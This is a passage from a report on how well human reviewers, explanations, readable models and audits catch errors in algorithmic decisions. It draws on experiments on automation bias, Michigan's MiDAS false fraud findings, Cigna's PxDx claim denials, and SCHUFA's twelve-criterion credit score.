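The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They measured how well the applicants would work by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They measured how well the applicants would repay a loan by lending each one 100 units of an experimental currency, which an investment turned into 300, and letting them decide how much to give back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. A "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score, while a "generic" AI also used gender and nationality.

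Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third had advice from the fair AI and a third from the generic one. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and, through LIME, how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

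The warning and the explanations did not prevent this. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and the professionals it advised discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the difference between men and women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained.

This happened even though the professionals paid rather little attention to either AI. When an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, yet bad advice still affected their choices.

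The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This seems fair for the kind of oversight it tested. But the professionals had the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI and could not ask for a document or call anyone. They had little at stake, and adding up numbers is an odd substitute for doing a real job. The study also measured bias across many choices, so it cannot show how many individual mistakes a reviewer would have caught.

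The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. This is more worrying for a bank's internal reviews, because a reviewer with this attitude might correct a wrong income but would be unlikely to question why the bank uses a stability number.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises research on this bias in people and distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as the bank's reviewer would if she confirmed a wrong refusal only because the model recommended it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as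 she would if she overlooked another man's missed payment in the applicant's credit record because no warning appeared on her screen.

Some of the worst results come from radiologists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

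Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold to the same side as the AI's. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent (38 of 560).

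The percentages from the two studies are hard to compare directly. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate would have been higher if it covered only cases with wrong advice, as the radiologists' figures do. The pathologists had also formed their own view before they saw the AI's estimate, which may have made them less likely to be misled.

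*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar order with people from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice was no higher than 9 per cent in either group. But participants could never correct information before they received advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission. Such errors may matter more to someone whose file contains a false record that nobody has flagged.

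Online experiments with laypeople may also overstate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small payments for small tasks, which gives workers a reason to hurry. The four studies without automation bias all involved experts doing tasks from their own field. This is a reason to be cautious about the laboratory evidence, but the radiologists did very badly even though they were experts reading mammograms.

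People also defer to advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* mentions an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the participants significantly less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. If a bank replaced its model with a junior loan officer's recommendation, its reviewers might therefore make many of the same errors.

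### Explanations have helped less than people hoped

Researchers long expected that people would notice a model's mistakes more easily if they could see how it worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw the formula behind it. The models varied in how many features they used, but were otherwise equivalent.

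Participants who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's results. But participants who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them from how odd the apartment was. This is some evidence against Rudin's view that reviewers need readable models. It comes from only one kind of task, though, and a loan officer who used the same short formula every day would probably stop being distracted by it.

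In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
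|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with an explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with an explanation | −9.1 |

The explanation marked the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced the model. With the biased models, it marked areas unrelated to the illness, which gave a careful reader a clue that something was wrong. Even so, showing the explanation recovered only about two of the eleven points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

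*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) also gives no clear evidence that explanations about fairness reduce automation bias. In the study, 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's advice. They agreed with the AI 58.85 per cent of the time without the explanations and 56.61 per cent with them, which was not a significant difference. Agreement is a poor measure of automation bias here, because the researchers counted agreement with right and wrong advice together.

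Explanations seem to help most when they save people work. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase excessive reliance on an AI, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A loan officer can check an explanation such as "income: €2,300, from the March payslip" in seconds, but she can't do that with the stability number.

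*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. Adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination usually outperformed both when the person was better. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

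This supports Green's doubts about people overseeing a system that predicts better than they do, but those doubts hardly apply to a reviewer who only corrects an incorrect income figure.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has scored the risk to the child from 1 to 20 for them. A technical fault later caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff unknowingly saw wrong scores for some families.

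*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores the staff saw on screen with recalculated scores to study how the staff responded to errors. The tool clearly influenced the staff, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

The staff had information that the tool lacked. They had heard or read the caller's account, and they could look at the county's records on the family. If the score suggested a low risk but the caller had described a serious injury, the staff had a reason to distrust the score, even if they did not understand the formula or suspect a fault.

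The researchers could tell that a score was wrong, but not whether overriding it led to the right decision for the child. Staff may also have overridden some correct scores for bad reasons. The study is still a better test than most laboratory experiments, because trained people made real decisions and nobody had told them to look for errors.

### Michigan's false fraud accusations

In Michigan, many findings of benefit fraud were wrong even when staff were involved. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud from October 2013. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports the results of a later state review. Up to August 2015, MiDAS decided 40,195 fraud cases by itself, and 85 per cent of its findings were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of the findings in those cases were wrong.

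There were about 34,000 false accusations when staff were not involved and almost 10,000 when they were. People accused of fraud could face heavy penalties as well as having to repay their benefits. According to claimants who later sued, the false accusations arose partly because the software spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Someone who worked for the first month and claimed benefits in the third could then appear to have hidden income, a mistake that a clerk with the weekly payslips could have seen.

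We can't conclude that staff halved the error rate, because nobody assigned the cases at random. The agency may have sent staff the cases with better evidence, and staff may have corrected almost nothing. If the cases were similar, staff did rather well. Suppose they received 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were false, and never cleared anyone who was guilty. They would have had to clear about 730 of the 850 innocent people to bring the error rate among the remaining accusations down to 44 per cent.

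The published figures fit both accounts because they cover only the accusations that remained. To tell which account was right, the agency would have needed to record what MiDAS proposed in each case, what staff changed and which changes were right. Even on the more favorable account, nearly half the people staff helped accuse of fraud were innocent, so nobody should have treated staff involvement as a sufficient safeguard.

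### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check whether a patient's diagnosis is on its list of acceptable illnesses for a given test or treatment. If it is not, one of the company's doctors can sign a denial.

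ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty denials. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

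Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the process was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

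Patients sued in California in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). California law requires a licensed health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. The judge reasoned that, if the allegations are true, PxDx made the decisions, and doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee it. A court must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took.

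The judge dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. He also found that PxDx had not been involved in three plaintiffs' denials, which shows how hard it can be for patients to know who or what reviewed their claims. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over almost 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were proposing a timetable running well into 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people.

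Opacity has little to do with this dispute. A list of procedures and matching illnesses is about as easy to understand as an automated system can be, and a doctor could see why it had flagged a claim without an explanation. But checking whether there was a good reason for the test means opening the patient's file, which takes time. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. If that is right, reviewing every claim thoroughly would have removed the financial reason for denying them.

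Cigna might still be right that it was entitled to deny most of these claims. An independent doctor could check by reading the full files for a random sample. The quick signatures would have cost patients much less if 2 per cent of the denials were wrong than if 40 per cent were.

### What the more successful reviewers had

Hotline staff in Allegheny County had information that did not come from the tool, while the bankers and recruiters in the European experiment had none. This is probably the most important difference between the two groups, but it cannot be the only one, because the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. Reading a mammogram takes judgement, and a suggestion can change what someone sees in it much more easily than what they see on a payslip.

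*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing it. A bank could easily arrange this by hiding the score until the reviewer has written down a provisional decision. The 38 correct estimates that pathologists abandoned show that deciding first does not always work. But if the reviewer changes her mind after seeing the score, the bank at least has a record of the change.

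No one can read a file in a second or two, but beyond some minimum, the effect of more time is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure gave in to wrong advice about as often as those without it, though their estimates were further from the truth when they did. An employer that doubles the time for each case may therefore reduce the size of mistakes without reducing their number.

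The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. In many review systems, reviewers can confirm a decision with one click but must fill in a form to change it. An organisation could require a short written reason for either choice, so that agreeing is no longer the easy option.

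An employer can make it much harder still for reviewers to disagree with the machine. UnitedHealth, another American insurer, faces a lawsuit over a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, says that internal documents set a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions, but if employees must stay within 1 per cent of its prediction, they have almost nothing left to decide.

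The Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores even when they had to ask a supervisor, so a small obstacle doesn't always stop people who are confident in their evidence. It probably helped that a supervisor could look at the same evidence and agree.

Most reviewers seldom find out whether they were right. The European professionals complained in interviews that they got no feedback on their own or the AI's performance, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. In lending, the feedback is also one-sided, because the bank notices when a reviewer reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, but never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A reviewer who learns only from this record will become increasingly reluctant to reverse decisions, even if her past reversals were right.

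### Reviewers who answer a complaint

None of these experiments tested a review on request. The radiologists, pathologists, bankers and hotline staff were making first decisions with advice, and the employees in Michigan most likely were too. A reviewer who answers a complaint starts from a decision her employer has already made. She also knows that someone thinks it is wrong and may have new documents that show why.

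These differences could make the reviewer more or less likely to correct a mistake. She can see from the complaint where to look, which should reduce errors of omission. But reversing a refusal means admitting that her employer made a mistake, which may be harder than ignoring a suggestion. There is little research on which effect is stronger.

The available figures come mostly from American health insurance, where patients can appeal. A congressional committee chair noted in 2023, as ProPublica reported, that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older and disabled people, appealed about one in five denials of advance approval for care. About 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives similar figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023: insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more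 than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded.

The appeal figures show that reviewers are willing to reverse decisions, which was not obvious from the experiments, but they do not show how well reviewers catch mistakes. Patients and their doctors probably appeal the denials they have the best chance of overturning, and they often add documents that the first reviewer did not have. A successful appeal may therefore mean that the file was incomplete rather than that the first decision was careless. Nobody has checked how many rejected appeals should have succeeded, or how many successful ones should have failed.

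One case from the Cigna dispute shows how an internal review can fail. In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. He then asked for an external review, and seven months after the test, an independent doctor found that it had been medically necessary.

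Both doctors who considered his appeals could read the result, and neither needed to understand how PxDx worked. The second doctor did not work for Cigna. One case cannot show that this independence changed the outcome, but it is a reason to test reviewers from outside the organisation as well as inside it.

Most people never appeal. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a denial from PxDx. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. Even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, they would miss any mistakes in the other 285,000 denials, because they would never see them.

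### The reply from defenders of review

Defenders of human review can accept nearly all of these findings and still think the experiments tested the wrong thing. The bankers could not make a phone call, and the radiologists could not ask for another scan. Real reviewers can do both, and their most useful contribution may be to ask a question that nobody else thought to ask. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

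This reply is strong for factual mistakes but weaker for ambiguous cases, because a reviewer's own preferences influence those most and it is hard to tell afterwards whether she was right. In the European experiment, participants' stated preferences for men or women, and for Italians or Germans, affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. A bank that gives its reviewers more freedom in close cases should therefore compare how those reviewers treat different groups.

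Defenders can also point out that reviewers do not have to be very accurate to be useful. If 30 of every 100 complaints are justified, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the mistakes does more good than harm as long as she wrongly reverses fewer than about 17 per cent of the correct refusals she reviews. The same person would do harm if the bank made her check every refusal. The argument depends on the figure of 30, which is invented, and few organisations know the true figure for their own complaints.

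A trial could measure how often human reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes. A benefits agency would assign several hundred complaints at random to one of three groups. Reviewers in the first group would see the algorithm's result and its explanation from the start, as they do now. Reviewers in the second would write down a provisional decision before seeing either. In the third, the reviewers would be people who do not work for the agency. A panel would then determine who had been entitled to the benefit, using all the documents but without knowing the algorithm's result or the reviewer's decision.

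With about 97 wrongful refusals in each group, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance. If three in ten complaints are justified, each group would need about 325 complaints. The panel should also examine a random sample of refusals that nobody complained about, to estimate how many mistakes are never reviewed.

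Mistakes are easier to study in benefit decisions than in loan decisions because the rules and documents usually show who was entitled to what. To measure directly how many of its refusals are wrong, a lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it normally refuses and see who repays, which would cost money.

If reviewers who decided before seeing the score caught many more mistakes and reversed no more of the correct refusals, agencies should hide the score until the reviewer has decided. If only the outside reviewers did better, the more likely problem would be the employer's influence, which redesigning the screen would not fix. If all three groups reversed correct and wrong refusals at nearly the same rate, the complaints procedure would be little better than chance, and the agency should spend the money on preventing mistakes instead.

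## Do opaque models decide better than readable ones?

On tabular data, such as incomes and missed payments, opaque models usually predict slightly better than the best readable ones, and sometimes no better. Their lead tends to be larger on text, speech and images. If a readable model would be just as accurate, a bank could avoid most of its reviewer's problems by using one. But if the readable model would make many more mistakes, using it to help the reviewer would mean wrongly refusing more applicants.

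### What one point of accuracy costs

A fair comparison means training opaque and readable models on the same past cases, testing them on cases neither has seen, and scoring them by the same measure. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the simplest measure, but it misleads when one outcome is rare. If 5 of every 100 borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is 95 per cent accurate. Lenders therefore also look at selectivity, or how well a score separates borrowers who default from those who repay.

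Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications and refuses 2,000 whichever model it uses. If the readable model is one percentage point less accurate than the opaque one, it makes 100 more mistakes. Because the number of refusals is fixed, each extra loan to someone who defaults means refusing someone who would have repaid, so the 100 extra mistakes are 50 bad loans and 50 wrongful refusals.

Suppose 100 of the refused applicants ask for a review, 30 of them were refused by mistake, and the readable model helps the reviewer catch 60 per cent of those mistakes instead of 40. The six extra corrections would roughly make up for losing a tenth of a point of accuracy, but not a whole point. These figures are invented, but if few people ask for a review, better reviews alone can justify only a very small loss of accuracy.

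With a readable model, staff may also notice a bad rule before it affects anyone. A test on past loans would not measure this benefit, and it covers only people the bank approved.

### Tables of facts

The best-known comparison concerns COMPAS. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS was right about 65 per cent of the time, and a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent.

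Rudin reports that three rules do about as well on the Florida data. They predict another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

Each of these methods makes a wrong prediction for about one defendant in three. Rearrest may be hard to predict from the available records, in which case a more complicated model would do no better. COMPAS is also secret but not especially complex, so beating it is weak evidence that a readable model can match the best opaque ones.

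Credit data are a better test. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of home-loan risk and then explain it. Rudin's team found that its best neural network was less than one percentage point more accurate than simple linear models, and the team entered a readable model instead.

Rudin explains such results by arguing that on many data sets a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, and one of them may well be simple. Marx, Calmon and Ustun found many almost equally accurate models for predicting reoffending. Rudin's argument is a reason to look for an accurate readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

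*XNNTab* (2025) compares opaque and readable models on seven data sets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones. The two familiar readable methods were logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and decision trees, which sort cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. The best opaque model scored higher than the better of these two on every data set, by 0.015 to 0.042 on five of them and by 0.098 and 0.190 on the other two.

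The gap shrank when the comparison included XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be readable. The best opaque model then led by no more than 0.02 on five data sets and by 0.064 on one, and trailed very slightly on the last. But a loan officer might still not find a neural network readable. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that comparisons that accompany a new model can unintentionally favour it.

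Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods only with each other, on 216 data sets. On questions with two possible answers, such as whether someone will repay, no method was consistently best. A bank that tries one readable model, finds it inaccurate and buys an opaque one may therefore have missed a more accurate readable model. The methods that did the most to keep a model short took much longer to train, but computing time matters little compared with wrongly refusing people.

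According to Górski, many lenders already prefer simple models because their staff find them easier to work with. Pre-trained models could change that. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) presents TabPFN, a model pre-trained on millions of artificial tables. A bank would give TabPFN the new application and the records of past customers, including who repaid, and get a prediction within seconds without training its own model.

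Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN outperformed all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Their main comparison rescales results so that the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This scaling is reasonable for ranking methods, but it can make a tiny difference look large and does not show how many more people a bank would judge correctly.

A reviewer would find TabPFN harder to follow than the bank's present risk model, because each prediction depends on the whole table of past customers as well as on the supplier's weights. To make such models readable, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) bases each prediction on a weighted average of past outcomes. The reviewer could then see which earlier customers counted most, but she still might not know why the pre-trained network treated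 them as similar to the current one.

### Text, speech and images

Unlike the columns in a table of loan applications, pixels have no names, and even a word such as "transfer" can refer to rent, a gift or a gambling debt. Opaque networks do well on images and text because they learn their own combinations of pixels or words. People have no name for what most of these combinations represent, so a readable model has to do without them or find substitutes.

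One substitute is a comparison with examples. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built a network that identifies 200 species of bird by matching parts of a photograph with parts of earlier photographs. It was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same kind of network without the matching. If the bank with 10,000 applications lost that much accuracy, it would wrongly refuse 175 more people.

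Another approach is to have the network extract facts that a person can check. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this with knee X-rays. Their network first estimated features a radiologist would record, such as how much the joint space had narrowed, and then graded the arthritis from those estimates alone. It did about as well as an ordinary network, and a doctor who disagreed with an estimate could correct it and get a new grade. But specialists must first label these features in many training images.

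Some organisations could leave out the unreadable input. A hospital cannot diagnose from an X-ray without the image, but a bank can lend without transaction texts. To find out what it would lose, the bank could remove the stability number and test the risk model again. It should test the model separately on people with short credit histories, because the texts may matter most for them and an overall average would hide this. An employer that records job interviews could keep only the transcripts. It would lose tone and hesitation, but it would have trouble defending a rejection based on those.

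### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, the German credit agency whose scoring had come before the EU's Court of Justice, introduced a score that people can calculate themselves. SCHUFA calls it the world's first "completely transparent" credit score and says consumers and companies see the same number. The new score uses twelve features, and mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the points for each. A consumer adviser quoted in Leitz's *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score* says SCHUFA previously used more than 250 features, while Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) puts the earlier number at around 100.

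| Criterion | Maximum points | Who gets the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 264 | People with none on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 117 | People with none |
| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 99 | People with none or one |
| Time at current address | 94 | People who moved in at least 20 years ago |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | People who have had one for at least 15 years |
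| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | People who have had one for at least 20 years |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 66 | People with none |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | People with no loan or a short one |
| Mortgage | 55 | People who have one |
| Identity check | 38 | People who have completed one |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | People with none, or none newer than two years |
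| Status of instalment loans | 19 | People who have properly repaid one |

The maximum SCHUFA score is 999. Someone with 680 points is in the "acceptable" class, which runs from 642 to 708. If she has not yet completed an identity check, she can see that doing so would raise her score to 718, which counts as "good", so she can work out a counterfactual explanation without asking anyone. A reviewer can also calculate how much an error changes the score. SCHUFA gives 100 points instead of 264 to someone who has settled a payment problem, so wrongly recording a settled problem could lower a person's score by 164 points.

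SCHUFA's description of the score includes no accuracy figure. The best available evidence is a briefing it gave during the model's development, when it hoped to launch by the end of 2024. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a SCHUFA manager said that newer data alone would have significantly improved the score. Dropping factors that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, cancelled out that gain, so the company expected selectivity to stay at its previous level.

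SCHUFA thus expected no loss compared with its old score, but some loss compared with the best score it could have built from the new data. It gave no figure for the second loss, which comes from making the score readable. The company already used logistic regression and kept it, mainly removing factors and the interactions between them, so this was not a comparison with modern AI.

### What SCHUFA still keeps back

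In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also sells companies a mortgage score separate from its new score. Hampel and Heck note in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt* that the press release for the new score had opened with the words "ein Score" (one score). According to *Bericht*, a summary of the investigation, SCHUFA has offered the mortgage score since summer 2025 without showing it to consumers in its app. It supplies the mortgage score about 300 times a week and the new score about 300,000 times.

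SCHUFA replies that it never promised a single score. In dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, it says it will publish the criteria for its mortgage score once that score becomes relevant to consumers. It still has about 50 credit scores and expects the new one to account for just over 80 per cent of them by the end of 2028.

That omission is fairly minor because there are few mortgage scores, although a mortgage matters more to most people than a phone contract. Reviewers may have more trouble with another service, which lets a few large customers buy summaries of a person's credit data, such as the total amount of their loans, and feed them into their own risk models. The person can see the underlying data, but SCHUFA says it does not know how these companies use the summaries. A bank could therefore refuse someone with a good published score because of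 a model that neither the applicant nor SCHUFA can read.

### Objections to readable models

Publishing a rule makes it easier to game. An identity check is worth 38 points but does not change anyone's finances, and if everyone completed one, it would no longer help predict who repays. The rule can also distort honest people's behaviour. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes people who feel they have to avoid switching providers to protect their scores. Someone who keeps an expensive bank account for this reason loses money without becoming a safer borrower. SCHUFA could publish the criteria and keep the exact points secret, but then nobody could check the calculation.

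A readable formula can still have opaque inputs, and publishing its points does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider a score. One man in the vzbv report wanted SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address, which can add up to 94 points. SCHUFA asked him to pay for an official certificate and did not tell him where it had got its date. Another man asked for a review and was told only that his score was correct and could not be changed.

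The complaints from March to May 2026 that the vzbv selected show that people can challenge the reasons for a score once they know the criteria. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his score of 695, and another person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. The vzbv chose striking complaints, so they do not show how common these problems are.

Reviewers may also trust a readable model too much. In the experiment with New York apartments, people who saw the formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes. They may instead ignore it, as the European bankers and recruiters often ignored good advice. A lender should therefore compare the final decisions people reach with each model, as well as the models' predictions.

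### How many cases a test would need

If two models disagree about 5 per cent of borrowers, a lender needs about 4,000 past cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy. To detect a difference of a tenth of a point, it needs about 400,000. A small bank cannot run the larger test, but SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people. It could compare its old score, its new score and the best opaque model it can build on the same borrowers, and publish the results. An outside expert should choose the opaque model, because SCHUFA has an interest in choosing a weak one.

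A bank could then give half its reviewers the readable model and half the opaque one, plant the same errors in both sets of files, and count how many good applicants each group still refused. If the opaque model was a point more accurate and its reviewers caught nearly as many errors, Rudin's rule would harm applicants more than it helped them. If the models were within a tenth of a point and reviewers corrected many more errors with the readable one, the bank would have little excuse for keeping a model its reviewers cannot follow.

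## What can an audit find that a single review cannot?

An audit can find faults that appear only when someone compares many cases, such as a model that wrongly refuses one group more often than another. It is much worse at finding a false record in one person's file. The audits that New York City and the EU now require have revealed less than they could, partly because the audited organisations decide much of what their auditors examine.

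### Faults that no single file contains

Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm wrongly refuses a benefit to 10 per cent of eligible employees and 15 per cent of eligible freelancers. A reviewer opens one freelancer's file, sees that the software misread an invoice, and corrects the decision. She cannot learn from that file that freelancers are wrongly refused more often. If the agency wrongly refused freelancers at the same rate as employees, they would have a third fewer wrongful refusals, but nobody can identify which refusals would have been avoided.

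The reviewer would not detect the gap from complaints either. Out of 680 entitled people in each group, the agency wrongly refuses about 68 employees and 102 freelancers. If one in ten of those wrongly refused complains, the reviewer gets about seven complaints from employees and ten from freelancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An auditor who checks everyone in both groups has a much better view. The number of people she needs in each group is roughly

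*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates of wrongful refusal. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap. *n* is about 680 for rates of 10 and 15 per cent and about 3,800 for rates of 10 and 12 per cent, so a small agency might never have enough cases to detect the smaller gap.

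She also has to go through about 1,360 files by hand to establish who was entitled. A bank's files would not show this for the loans it refused.

An audit can also examine the reviewers. ProPublica used internal records of hundreds of thousands of Cigna denials to calculate that reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, a figure that is disputed. A patient could not have calculated this from a single denial letter.

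An audit may well miss rare errors in the data. If a data broker confuses one job applicant in a thousand with a namesake, a sample of 680 has only about an even chance of including such a person. If it does, the auditor would probably still miss the error, because a namesake's job history looks as plausible as anyone else's.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that what an auditor can find depends on her access. They distinguish access to a system's outputs, to its inner workings, and to information about how its developers built and tested it. In practice an auditor might get some combination of these.

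| Access | What the auditor can do | Faults she can find | Faults she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit test cases and compare the results | Different results for near-identical people, higher error rates for one group | Rare failures that her test cases do not trigger, and the causes of those she finds |
| Outputs and documentation | Also read how the developers chose their data, built the model and tested it | Unrepresentative training data, use for an unsuitable purpose, known problems that nobody fixed | Anything the documents omit or misdescribe |
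| Full access to model and data | Also search the training data, inspect the weights and retrain the model | Rare failures, bad training records, traits that the model infers without showing it | False records about new applicants, and workings that nobody can yet interpret |

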